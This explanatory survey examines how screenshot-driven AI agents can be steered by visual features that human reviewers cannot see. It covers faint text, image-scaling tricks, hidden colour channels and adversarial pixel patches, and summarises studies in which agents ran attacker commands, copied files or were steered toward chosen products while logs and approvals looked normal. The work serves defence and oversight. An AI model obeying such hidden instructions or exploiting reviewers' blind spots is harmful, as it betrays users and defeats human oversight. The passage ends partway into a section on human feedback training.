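# Human review of AI agents' screenshots when the decisive visual features are invisible to people

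## What does the agent see, and what does its reviewer see?

A screenshot-driven agent is an AI system that reads images of a screen and acts by clicking, typing or scrolling. Developers can build one with Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Google's *Computer use* or a similar product from OpenAI. They use these agents to fill in forms, test websites and compare prices across shops. The agent needs no special connection to a program, so it can try to operate any program that a person can use by looking and clicking. Some agents also read the DOM or the accessibility tree, which are structured descriptions of a page or screen, but a screenshot-driven agent works mainly from pixels.

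People oversee these agents largely by looking at the same screens, and they tend to assume they can see whatever influenced the agent. That assumption fails when a screenshot contains a hidden visual cause, which is a feature that changes the agent's action but that a reviewer does not perceive under normal viewing, such as very faint text. The feature may be there by accident, or someone may have planted it. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on webpages or inside images may override the user's instructions.

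### One step of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a well-reviewed USB-C cable for under $15. The agent has searched a shop's website, and a page of results is now on the screen.

Software around the model captures that screen as an image. In some designs, a screen parser then annotates the image. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser that finds the buttons, text and images on a screen, puts numbered boxes over them and lists what each box contains. The software usually also has to resize the image to fit the model's input. The result is the model-side image, the exact pixels that enter the model after resizing, compression and annotation.

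The agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the agent's next action. The model works on numbers, so the image must first be converted into them. The usual method cuts the image into small squares and converts each one into a token, the unit of model input. Anthropic's models use squares of 28 by 28 pixels, according to the company's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, and OpenAI's recent models use 32 by 32. A price on the results page might cover three or four squares.

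The model receives these tokens along with the text of the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a record of earlier steps. It then generates text, typically some reasoning about the screen, a plan and an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. Google's recent models also give a short stated reason for each action, called an "intent". Ordinary software reads the coordinates, scales them back up to the real screen and clicks. The page for one cable opens, the software takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model replies without requesting another action.

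Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, a paper on detecting planted instructions, write the whole step in one line:

a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t)

Here p is the prompt, meaning the developer's instructions plus the user's request. The history h_t holds the earlier screenshots paired with the actions that followed them, x_t is the current screenshot, and π is the model, treated as a rule for choosing actions. The result, a_t, is the next action. For the cable, p contains the request, h_t the search, x_t the results page and a_t the click on one product. The formula also shows what it means for a feature of the image to cause an action. Hold p and h_t fixed, alter only that feature of x_t, and see whether a_t changes. (Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a single changed action proves little.)

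Real systems are messier than this. π receives the model-side image, which may differ from the screenshot as captured. The history is often shorter than the full record because screenshots take up a lot of room. Anthropic suggests, for most of its models, keeping the last three screenshots as a reasonable default and dropping older ones in batches. One screenshot can also support several actions. Anthropic's models may return a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot all together. OpenAI's sample software captures the screen only after the whole batch has run, so it doesn't record the screens in between. OpenAI now recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write a script, which can include loops and conditions in one call. A trajectory, the ordered record of an agent's screenshots, stated reasoning and actions during a task, can therefore contain many more actions than screenshots.

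### Where people come in

Someone who watches live sees the screen itself, at full size and in motion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user tests of Magentic-UI, a research interface that shows the live browser next to a running text account of the agent's plan and actions. The user can take over the browser at any moment. Even a live view may differ from what the agent sees. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, operates a user's computer, it hides the windows of other apps and leaves its own terminal window visible to the user, but Anthropic excludes that window from the agent's screenshots.

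Slowness is the bigger problem with watching live. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that a human expert might finish in a couple. Eight of the twelve participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later rather than watch it live.

A reviewer can next intervene when asked to approve a proposed action. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do its safe work first and to ask the user immediately before a risky step, such as deleting data, sending a message or confirming a payment. The request should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will apply the data or change. Google's system can return a safety decision with an action that allows it, requires confirmation or blocks it. Anthropic adds that an application that asks for confirmation should do so before each consequential action in a batch,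 because a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn.

For the cable, the agent would pause for approval at the button that places the order. The important decision, which cable to buy, was made several screens earlier, and the approver may never have looked at the results page. Some approvers start with no screenshot. Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio lists the main contents of the email that asks a person to review an agent's request: the agent, the tool, who set it up, a deadline, a link to the activity and a field for typing Yes or No. The list doesn't include a screenshot. The reviewer is supposed to follow the link and look at the activity before answering, but can reply to the email without doing so.

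Finally, a reviewer can read the trajectory after the fact. Microsoft offers a replay of the session's screenshots with the type, coordinates and time of each action, and a transcript with reasoning messages. But an administrator can set these detailed logs to omit the screenshots (the ordinary transcript keeps them). The detailed logs last seven days by default, so they may be gone if a user queries the cable order two weeks later. The stated reasoning may also be missing, because the models that support Anthropic's current toolset omit their thinking text by default, and a developer has to request a summary of it.

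### Where the two pictures part

Resizing makes the most measurable difference. On Anthropic's standard resolution tier, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 1456 by 819, with over 40 percent fewer pixels, and padding then extends the bottom edge to a whole number of squares. Software computes each new pixel from several old ones, which blurs fine detail. This can remove features that a person can read at full size, or produce patterns that nobody could see at full size.

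How much this matters depends on the model. The same 1920 by 1080 screenshot fits Anthropic's high-resolution tier without resizing, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at the setting OpenAI recommends for this work, takes an ordinary screenshot at its original size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* says that, for the 4.6 family of models, the service shrank oversized screenshots itself, so the model chose where to click from a "degraded version". The current toolset rejects oversized screenshots, so the developer has to resize them. This helps reviewers because the developer's software now holds the smaller image and could save it, though nothing requires it to.

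JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail, which leaves small errors, often around the edges of text, whereas PNG keeps every pixel unchanged. Anthropic accepts both formats and suggests that developers consider compressing large screenshots. If the model received a JPEG and the log stored a PNG, the two images would look alike to a person but differ in many pixel values. The numbered boxes that the parser adds, by contrast, are easy to see, but they appear only in the model's image and not on the user's screen.

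The reviewer's display also affects what they can see. A 16-inch MacBook Pro captures its screen at 3456 by 2234 pixels, and Anthropic's software shrinks the screenshot before sending it to the model. Someone reading the log, perhaps on another machine, may view the screenshot in a small side panel, on a dim monitor and from an angle. The model receives the same pixel values whatever the lighting. It can also zoom in on one region at full resolution and read a line of text that appears to the reviewer only as a smudge in the main screenshot.

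Even an accurate screenshot can differ from what a reviewer sees on the screen moments later. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten desktop tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small and covers only one model, but a web page can rearrange itself in far less time than these delays. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) show the effect of such a delay with a deliberately simple test in which the agent has to click a moving balloon. In one run, the agent picked the right spot for the frame it had received, but the click missed by 84 pixels because the balloon had moved.

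They distinguish four timing failures. The evidence may disappear before the agent captures it (missed), or the agent may act on an old frame when a newer one is available (stale). An action can also be right when the agent commits to it but wrong when it arrives (invalidated), or it can arrive after the opportunity has passed (late).

On the shop's page, an advertisement could load after the agent takes its screenshot and push the results down, so that the agent's click lands on the advertisement. A person watching live sees the agent click an advertisement for no apparent reason, while someone reading the trajectory sees a click on a suitable cable, followed by a page for a different product. Waiting for a person's approval lengthens the delay between screenshot and click, which is why a sample program from OpenAI checks the target's position again just before it clicks.

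A model receives colour as numbers, typically three per pixel, each from 0 to 255, so even a small difference between letters and background is present in its input. People need a certain amount of contrast to see anything, and more to see fine detail such as small type. Du and colleagues describe planted text that contrasts only weakly with its surroundings and leaves the overall look of a page unchanged. OpenAI warns that its models, in turn, can have trouble with small text, rotated text and lines that differ only in style, all of which a person may make out easily.

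### Three ways to miss a cause

Sometimes the reviewer never receives the image that contains the decisive feature. The approval email may have no screenshot, the log may keep the original capture instead of the resized image in which the pattern appeared, or the decisive screen may appear only briefly in the middle of a batch. Looking more closely doesn't help in these cases, because someone first has to save the right image and show it to the reviewer.

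In other cases the reviewer has the same pixels as the agent but cannot perceive the feature in them. For example, if text is too faint to see on a white page, a perfect copy of the file will look just as blank on the same monitor. The reviewer then needs software that alters the image to make the feature visible, or that reads the image independently and reports what it finds.

Reviewers sometimes miss evidence that is in plain view. In one of the Magentic-UI sessions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran, a participant was using the agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. Better contrast or resolution would not have helped, because the mismatch was already visible. Whether a reviewer notices such a mismatch depends on how the interface lays out its information and how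 much of it there is.

These cases are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. The distinctions depend partly on viewing conditions. A pale footnote that nobody could read in a side panel may be legible at full size, and if it is, a reviewer who still misses it has failed to notice it.

A reviewer who cannot see the cause may still see that the action is wrong. Suppose faint text on the results page leads the agent to choose a $90 pair of headphones. The reviewer doesn't know why, but knows the user asked for a cable under $15, and refuses the order. Du and colleagues define a successful attack as one that pushes the agent's action, a_t, into a set of actions that deviate from the user's instruction. A person can often recognise such an action just by comparing it with the instruction.

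But suppose the page offers two cables, at $11.99 and $12.49, each with 4.6 stars, and the faint text tips the agent towards the more expensive one. Both cables satisfy the request. The agent might say it chose that cable for its braided cord, which is a good reason. The reviewer compares the order with the instruction, finds nothing wrong and approves it. A seller who could tip that choice for thousands of shoppers would profit, and no single order would look suspicious.

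## Which hidden image content has been shown to change what agents do?

Researchers have tested several ways to hide content in an image: very faint text, text that appears only when software shrinks the image, content in places or colours that people don't see, and small changes spread over many pixels. The results are hard to compare because studies define success differently. Some check only whether a model can read the hidden content. Others check whether the model outputs the action the attacker wants, or whether that action then changes anything on the computer.

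The attackers in these studies also differ in their access to the model. Some can only use a product as any customer would, while others have the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret.

### Faint text

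Take black text at 2 percent opacity on a white page. Each pixel of a letter is a mixture of 2 percent black (0) and 98 percent white (255):

0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 255 = 249.9, or about 250

Web accessibility rules require ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 so that people can read it. The ratio is (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. On a white page, grey text meets the requirement if its pixel value is about 118 or lower. A pixel value of 250 has a luminance of about 0.956, so its ratio against white is 1.05 / 1.006, or about 1.04 to 1.

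A person can easily miss the difference between pixel values of 250 and 255, but the model receives them as different numbers, arranged in the same letter shapes as ordinary black text.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (July 2026) measured how well models read such text on phone screens. They displayed the sentence "This is a line of text" at opacities from 2 to 20 percent, with 20 trials at each level. At 2 percent, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19 and AutoGLM-Phone, a small model built for phones, in 18. At 8 percent and above, every model read it in every trial. An attacker doesn't need any model's weights to use such text, but does need a malicious app on the user's phone.

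A model can read hidden text without obeying it. Zhang and colleagues measured whether models read such text, and deliberately left out the work of wording an instruction so that a model would follow it. They did demonstrate one complete attack, on an open-source phone agent called AppAgent. The user asked the agent to send a message to a friend, but hidden notices led it first to wait and then to type something else, which ran a command on the PC that was controlling the phone. This single demonstration shows that an agent can obey hidden text, but not how often that happens.

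Similar evidence comes from a commercial product, Perplexity's AI browser Comet. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, describes an attack on Comet's assistant. A Comet user can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. When the page contained faint instructions, the assistant treated them as commands and used its browser tools to carry them out. This is an example of visual prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in an image or on a screen and the agent may follow them. Chaikin and Sahib had no access to the model's weights. They reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published the post on October 21. The post demonstrates the attack but doesn't give a success rate.

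The researchers couldn't tell whether Comet's model read the faint text itself or received it from a separate text-recognition program, because Comet is not open source. A separate program produces text that could be logged for a reviewer to check, whereas a model that reads the pixels directly may leave no such record.

### Text that appears only after resizing

An attacker can make an image that looks like an ordinary picture at full size but shows a line of legible text in the shrunken copy the model receives. The same effect can make a finely striped shirt show broad, wavy bands in a small video thumbnail that the shirt itself doesn't have.

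*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how researchers used a harmless-looking image to make Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, send a user's data to an attacker. They did this without the models' weights, and they list Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and the Genspark agent among the other products affected. The idea of attacking models through image scaling is older, as SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out, but earlier targets couldn't send a user's email or read their calendar.

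These findings apply only indirectly to agents that work from screenshots. In the Gemini CLI case, the user gives the assistant an image file. An image planted on a web page fills only part of the screenshot, and how much the screenshot shrinks depends on the user's display and the agent's software. An agent whose model accepts the screenshot at full size, as GPT-6 Astra can, doesn't shrink it.

If the developer saves the model-side image, this is also the easiest hidden content in this section for a reviewer to find, because the reviewer can simply read the text.

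### Places and colours that people don't see

Many phones have screens with rounded corners and a camera cutout, but their screenshots are full rectangles that include pixels the screen never shows. Zhang and colleagues put the words "open my events" in the hidden corners of two Android phones. All five open-source agents they tested recognised the words. As with the faint text, the researchers counted recognition as success, whether or not the agent acted on the words.

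Someone holding the phone cannot see this content, but someone who opens the screenshot on a PC might, so reading the trajectory afterwards could reveal more than watching the agent live.

Colour can hide content from both reviewers. An image can be split into one brightness channel and two colour channels, called Cb and Cr. People see fine detail mostly through differences in brightness and are much worse at seeing it in colour alone, so JPEG files usually store colour in less detail than brightness. But a change in colour alone still alters the numbers a model receives.

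Zhang and colleagues hid text and icons in the colour channels of screenshots. GPT-4o read the text in every trial when the colour values differed by one level out of 255, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so at two levels. AutoGLM-9B, the smallest model, needed up to 15. To recognise an icon reliably in a single colour channel, GPT-4o needed a difference of 7 or 8 levels, and AutoGLM-9B needed 20 to 29.

The researchers assumed that a malicious app could alter the agent's screenshot file before the agent read it. The phone never displays the hidden content, so a person watching it sees a normal screen. The altered file may end up in the log, because AppAgent and a related agent, AppAgentX, keep their screenshots for replay. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who inspected the log closely could spot faint text, so an attacker might prefer colour. Tampering with the screenshot worked in 19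 or 20 of 20 trials on each of four of the five agents. The fifth, MobA, was unaffected because it sends screenshots straight to the PC without saving them on the phone.

### Small changes to many pixels

In the remaining studies, the hidden content is a pattern of slight changes to many pixels, rather than text or a picture of something. The pattern looks at most like faint grain, but it pushes the model towards a particular output. Researchers limit the change to any pixel value with a perturbation bound, ε. With ε = 8/255, for example, no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

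A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose one part of a model adds up the pixel values, multiplying each value i by a weight wᵢ. If each value changes by δᵢ, the total changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Since no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, the largest possible change is

ε × Σ |wᵢ|

This sum grows with the number of values. A picture of 900 by 900 pixels has 2.43 million values, so tiny changes can add up to a large effect if each one pushes the sum in the right direction. Random grain doesn't add up this way because its changes mostly cancel out. Real models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but the calculation also suggests why these attackers want the weights, which they can use to work out the direction in which to change each value.

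Aichberger and colleagues tested altered patches covering about a seventh of the screen in a desktop background and in a social media post. They allowed pixel values to change by up to 25/255, though on the desktop the limit averaged only about 3/255 across the patch. They used agents built on Llama 3.2 Vision models, whose weights they had. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote, word for word, a short program to either fill the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

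A patch tuned to one screenshot worked every time on that screenshot and never on a different one. Patches tuned to a range of screens and requests also worked on screens and requests not used in tuning. They succeeded every time when the model chose its words without randomness, and 75 to 90 percent of the time at the most random setting tested. When the agent first had to navigate to the social media site itself, the success rate without randomness on screens not used in tuning fell to 67 percent for the memory attack and 42 percent for the website attack. One patch worked on all three models it was tuned to but failed completely on a fourth model from the same family.

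In *WebInject* (2025), Wang, Bloch and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls a whole web page and tries to make the agent click a chosen spot. With ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded 96.3 to 97.5 percent of the time on five open-weight models: UI-TARS, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The attack required each model's weights, and they didn't test it on closed models. It counted as a success if the model produced exactly the chosen action in a single step, given a made-up history of earlier actions. Pop-ups with written instructions, which people can see, succeeded at most 34.5 percent of the time on any of these models.

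These patterns can be fragile. Monitors' colour profiles slightly change the pixel values in a screenshot, and Wang and colleagues had to allow for this. When they tried earlier methods that ignored these changes, including the one from Aichberger and colleagues, the success rate was zero on all five models.

After a model writes the attacker's command, the agent's software must still accept it and carry it out before any damage is done. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) measured how many attacks survive each stage. The researchers placed an altered image on web pages that an agent visited during a harmless task, to try to make it run a damaging command. They tested 600 cases, combining 15 attack goals, two kinds of page, four harmless tasks and five open models. The image changes were larger than in the other studies, at about 32 levels out of 255, and the researchers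 used each model's own weights to attack it.

The paper reports three measures of attack success. T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the attacker's full text. TAPR is the share in which the agent's software recognises the output as the intended action, opening a terminal and entering the command. E2E-ASR is the share in which the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a private key copied or a service stopped.

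| Model | Text produced (T-ASR) | Action recognised (TAPR) | Computer changed (E2E-ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time, but the attack never achieved its goal because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Judged by text alone, it would have ranked as the most vulnerable of the five. The word-for-word test used by Aichberger and colleagues and the exact-click test in *WebInject* both check only the model's output, so their high rates are more comparable to those in the first column than to those in the last.

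The attack's success also depended on the image's position. In a separate check, the altered image produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials when Liu and colleagues moved it elsewhere on the page.

In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A reviewer could find the extra command in the trajectory without knowing what caused it. But all four harmless tasks in the main test also involved opening a terminal, so a reviewer skimming the screenshots might see nothing odd.

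### When the agent's choice looks reasonable

The attack closest to the cable example leaves no odd command to find. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered a single product picture in a mock online shop, an attack they call PRAC. The altered picture draws a larger share of the model's attention on the page, and the model then tends to choose that product. Attention is the mechanism by which a model gives some tokens more weight than others as it writes.

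The shop showed five products of the same kind, such as five T-shirts, without prices, so any choice was legitimate. The attacker did not control the picture's position or the products around it. When the target product's picture was altered in a way meant to go unnoticed by people (ε = 8/255), the agents chose that product 83.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 20.7 percent when the picture was unaltered. The researchers tested four open-weight models, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and EvoCUA, and the averages for individual models and prompt styles ranged from 64.4 to 98.9 percent. Writing "Choose this product" visibly on the picture worked only 35.5 percent of the time.

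The effect was weaker on a mock accommodation site with eight listings, where the agent could also consider price, rating and room type. The target's share rose from 11.2 percent to an average of 50.5 percent, ranging from 25.5 percent for GLM-4.6V to 89.4 percent for Qwen3-VL. The extra information may have helped some agents resist, but the altered picture also filled less of the screen, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

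The attacker needs the weights of the target model or of the model it was built from. Companies often train an open-weight model further for their own product. Pictures tuned to the original model worked almost as well on three models made this way, but on a fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, the success rate dropped to between 35 and 58 percent. Pictures tuned to three open models together had almost no effect on two small closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. So there is good evidence of a threat to agents built on open-weight models, but little so far that it extends to the leading closed models.

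For a reviewer, a single purchase reveals almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that one product picture in a hundred carries such a change. If the agent picks a certain product, the averages from Seip and Hein imply that the chance its picture is altered rises from 1 percent to only about 4 percent:

(0.01 × 0.837) / (0.01 × 0.837 + 0.99 × 0.207) ≈ 0.039

The agent often picks unaltered products. A shop that compared thousands of purchases might notice that agents choose one T-shirt far more often than others, but that could have an innocent explanation, because models also chose some unaltered products much more often than others.

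### Can people really not see it?

None of these teams reports testing what people noticed in the images. They have different reasons for expecting people to miss the hidden content.

| Source | Size of the change | Grounds for expecting people to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Text at 2 to 5% opacity | A threshold taken from vision research |
| Chaikin and Sahib | Faint coloured text | Their own judgement |
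| Trail of Bits | Text that appears after shrinking | The full-size image looks harmless |
| Seip and Hein | Up to 8/255 | Their own judgement and earlier attack studies |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 16/255 | Earlier attack studies |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Up to 25/255 | Earlier attack studies |
| Liu and colleagues | About 32/255 | The altered image passes for ordinary page content |

The threshold below which people can't see faint text is not well established. Zhang and colleagues put it at about 5 percent opacity and cite a 1968 study by Campbell and Robson, who tested how well people see striped patterns, not text. In good conditions, people in that study could detect broad stripes at contrasts below 1 percent. Small letters are harder to see than broad stripes, but someone with a good monitor might well notice large letters at 2 percent. Chaikin and Sahib describe their text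 as "nearly-invisible" in one place and "imperceptible" in another.

Researchers tend to cite one another on how large a pixel change can be without being noticed. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work generally considers changes of up to 16/255 stealthy. Aichberger and colleagues also take their bound from the literature, but they took extra steps to reduce visible artefacts on the desktop, which suggests that they didn't trust the bound alone. Seip and Hein accept that viewers may take their altered picture for a low-quality photo, which could be enough for the attacker because such photos are common in shops.

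The bound ε is a poor measure of visibility because it limits the size of each change without accounting for the pattern or the background. A change of 8 levels may disappear in a photo of grass but show up as blotches on a clear sky. The black text at 2 percent opacity differs from the white page by only 5 levels, so it would fit within even the strictest bound in the table. Only a test with people can show whether they notice the result.

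Vision researchers have run such tests on other kinds of images and found that people are more sensitive than the bound suggests. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of nearly identical pictures. In one example, both were photos of the same vase, but the researchers had altered one so that image-recognition models would label it a cat and the other so that they would label it a truck. When asked which picture looked more like a cat, people picked the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, a quarter of the bound in PRAC.

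The bias was small, and it appeared even though participants felt they were choosing between two copies of the same photo. The models in the experiment classified images, whereas an agent chooses actions, so the result may not carry over to product pictures. If it does, a reviewer who compares the pictures to check the agent's choice might also lean slightly towards the altered product, without knowing why.

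## Can hidden visual causes arise without an attacker?

A model learns whatever patterns in its training images help it give the right answer, and some of those patterns mean nothing to people. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that merely tends to accompany the right answer, as when it recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on. People can see grass, but if the pattern is too faint or strange for them to notice, the model has acquired a hidden visual cause that nobody planted.

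### Patterns that predict but mean nothing to people

The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers, which are models that only assign labels to pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number f(x) that can be computed from an image x, such as a score for how furry it looks. In a choice between two labels, y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

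E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over images. A useful feature is also robust if it still tends to agree after the most damaging change δ within a set limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but tiny changes can cancel or reverse it. If y · f(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary photos and a tiny change can lower it by 0.5, the average can fall to −0.2, where the feature points to the wrong label. Ordinary training doesn't penalize this weakness, because it rewards a model only for being right on the images it is given.

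To find out whether such features exist in real photos, Ilyas and colleagues very slightly altered each photo in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, until an existing classifier assigned it a chosen wrong label. They then relabelled the photo to match, so one that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. They also ran the test on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger photo collection.

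| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule in the last row, every cat might be labeled "deer", so a model that learned what people see would call ordinary cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The new model scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 percent, so it must have learned something from the slight alterations that also helps identify real deer.

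Goh (2019) tested this interpretation in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspecting that the alterations had added faint traces of features that people do recognise, an effect called leakage. To check, Goh trained a simple model that could use only robust features. With random wrong labels, it scored 23.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, so leakage explains part of that result. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the last row of the table.

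Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran made alterations that fooled one classifier 98.6 percent of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8 percent of the time. A model trained on these pictures scored 2.5 percent on ordinary photos. The alterations exploited quirks of a single classifier and contained nothing useful about deer or cats. When Nakkiran repeated the original fixed-rule test with standard alterations, the new model gave the correct label 23.7 percent of the time and followed the false labelling rule 40.4 percent of the time. With another way of limiting the alterations, the figures were 33.2 and 27.3 percent. The effect appeared in both versions, but its size depended on how the pictures were made.

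Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that some alterations exploit quirks. They had originally claimed only that useful features of this kind exist and that models rely on them.

Later work supports a mixed explanation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the mislabelled-picture result and then compared standard alterations with ones made to exploit one model's quirks. After small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the altered pictures, the standard alterations still produced the chosen wrong label 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for the others.

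In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are real features. They made pictures that contained only non-robust features and trained models on them in several ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, another photo collection, a model trained with labels kept 64.5 percent of the accuracy it would have had with natural pictures. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by restoring noisy pictures, kept only 14.1 percent. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

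There are other explanations for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into their internal numbers than they have room to keep apart. They also write that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

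### From classifiers to vision-language models

Vision-language models usually use an image encoder to turn a picture into numbers. Many of these encoders learned by matching pictures with their captions. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders of several types in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* and found that the encoders record how a picture was made, including details that people often can't see.

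The researchers processed photos with six levels of JPEG compression and trained a simple classifier to recover the level from the encoder's output. With some caption-trained encoders, the classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. It could also recover how much a photo had been sharpened or resized.

These traces can interfere with recognition. In one test, the researchers classified a photo by finding the photos in a collection with the most similar encoder outputs. Accuracy fell for some encoders when photos of the wrong class had the same compression as the test photo and photos of the right class did not. In another test, they photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photo from each pair to search for the other. One encoder found the match almost every time when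 the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the match. Its success rate fell below 85 percent when the rest came from the same type of camera as the search photo.

Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive. Ramos and colleagues think this is because these encoders are seldom trained on pictures with heavy random changes, and adding such changes reduced the traces in a model the researchers trained themselves. The effect has limits. *From What to How* (2025) reports that misleading visual correlations affect CLIP, a widely used caption-trained encoder, less than they affect simpler classifiers, though they still misled it in some cases.

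A shop could create such a trace by accident, for example if its software compresses photos of discounted products more heavily than others. An agent's encoder could register the difference even if every photo looked equally sharp to a shopper. But the rest of the model might not use it, and Ramos and colleagues didn't test whether any agent acts on such a trace.

### Does appearance change what agents choose?

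Studies of agents' choices mostly use changes that people can see. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and changed only the appearance of one item on each. They tested 48 variations on four agents, with 50 trials for each. A coloured background raised the item's share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average. For OpenAI's agent, an orange background raised the share from 36.4 to 49.6 percent, while moving the item to a sidebar cut it to 5.5 percent. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect.

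One of the researchers' changes, blurring the item's picture by one pixel, is subtle enough that a reviewer might miss it. With that blur, OpenAI's agent clicked the item 23.3 percent of the time instead of 36.4 percent. The drop may be due to chance, because image blur had little effect overall and none of the heavier blurs to the picture was among the five least-clicked variations for that agent.

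In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to choose between pairs of images of products, houses, hotels or job candidates. The researchers used an image generator to make some pictures more appealing, for instance by adding warm light and plants to a hotel lobby. A single round of editing typically raised an image's chance of being chosen by 20 to 40 percentage points. People responded similarly in a study with 154 participants, choosing the original pictures in about 30 percent of comparisons and the final edited versions in 62 to 68 percent. Some edits also added small amenities, which could be a sensible reason to choose one hotel over another.

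The look of text can also matter. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested models that had to answer questions from text shown as an image. Turning all the text red or the whole background yellow made little difference, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

An agent may also respond to something its own software adds to the screenshot, such as a label. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) notes that when a model picks the product labelled A at the top left of an image, it may favour the product, the position or the letter. The study uses a statistical model to separate these effects. A reviewer who sees only the original screenshot would not see such a label, so it would be a hidden cause that no attacker planted.

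None of these experiments shows an agent making a choice because of an accidental feature that people can't perceive. The evidence for expecting this is indirect: classifiers learn such features, encoders retain invisible traces, and agents respond to irrelevant details that people can see. The attacks on product pictures described earlier show that an invisible pattern can steer an agent's choice, but an attacker tuned those patterns to do so.

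### When people's ratings train the agent

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they favour more likely. If the raters can't see what caused an action, they may reward an agent for relying on the wrong visual feature.

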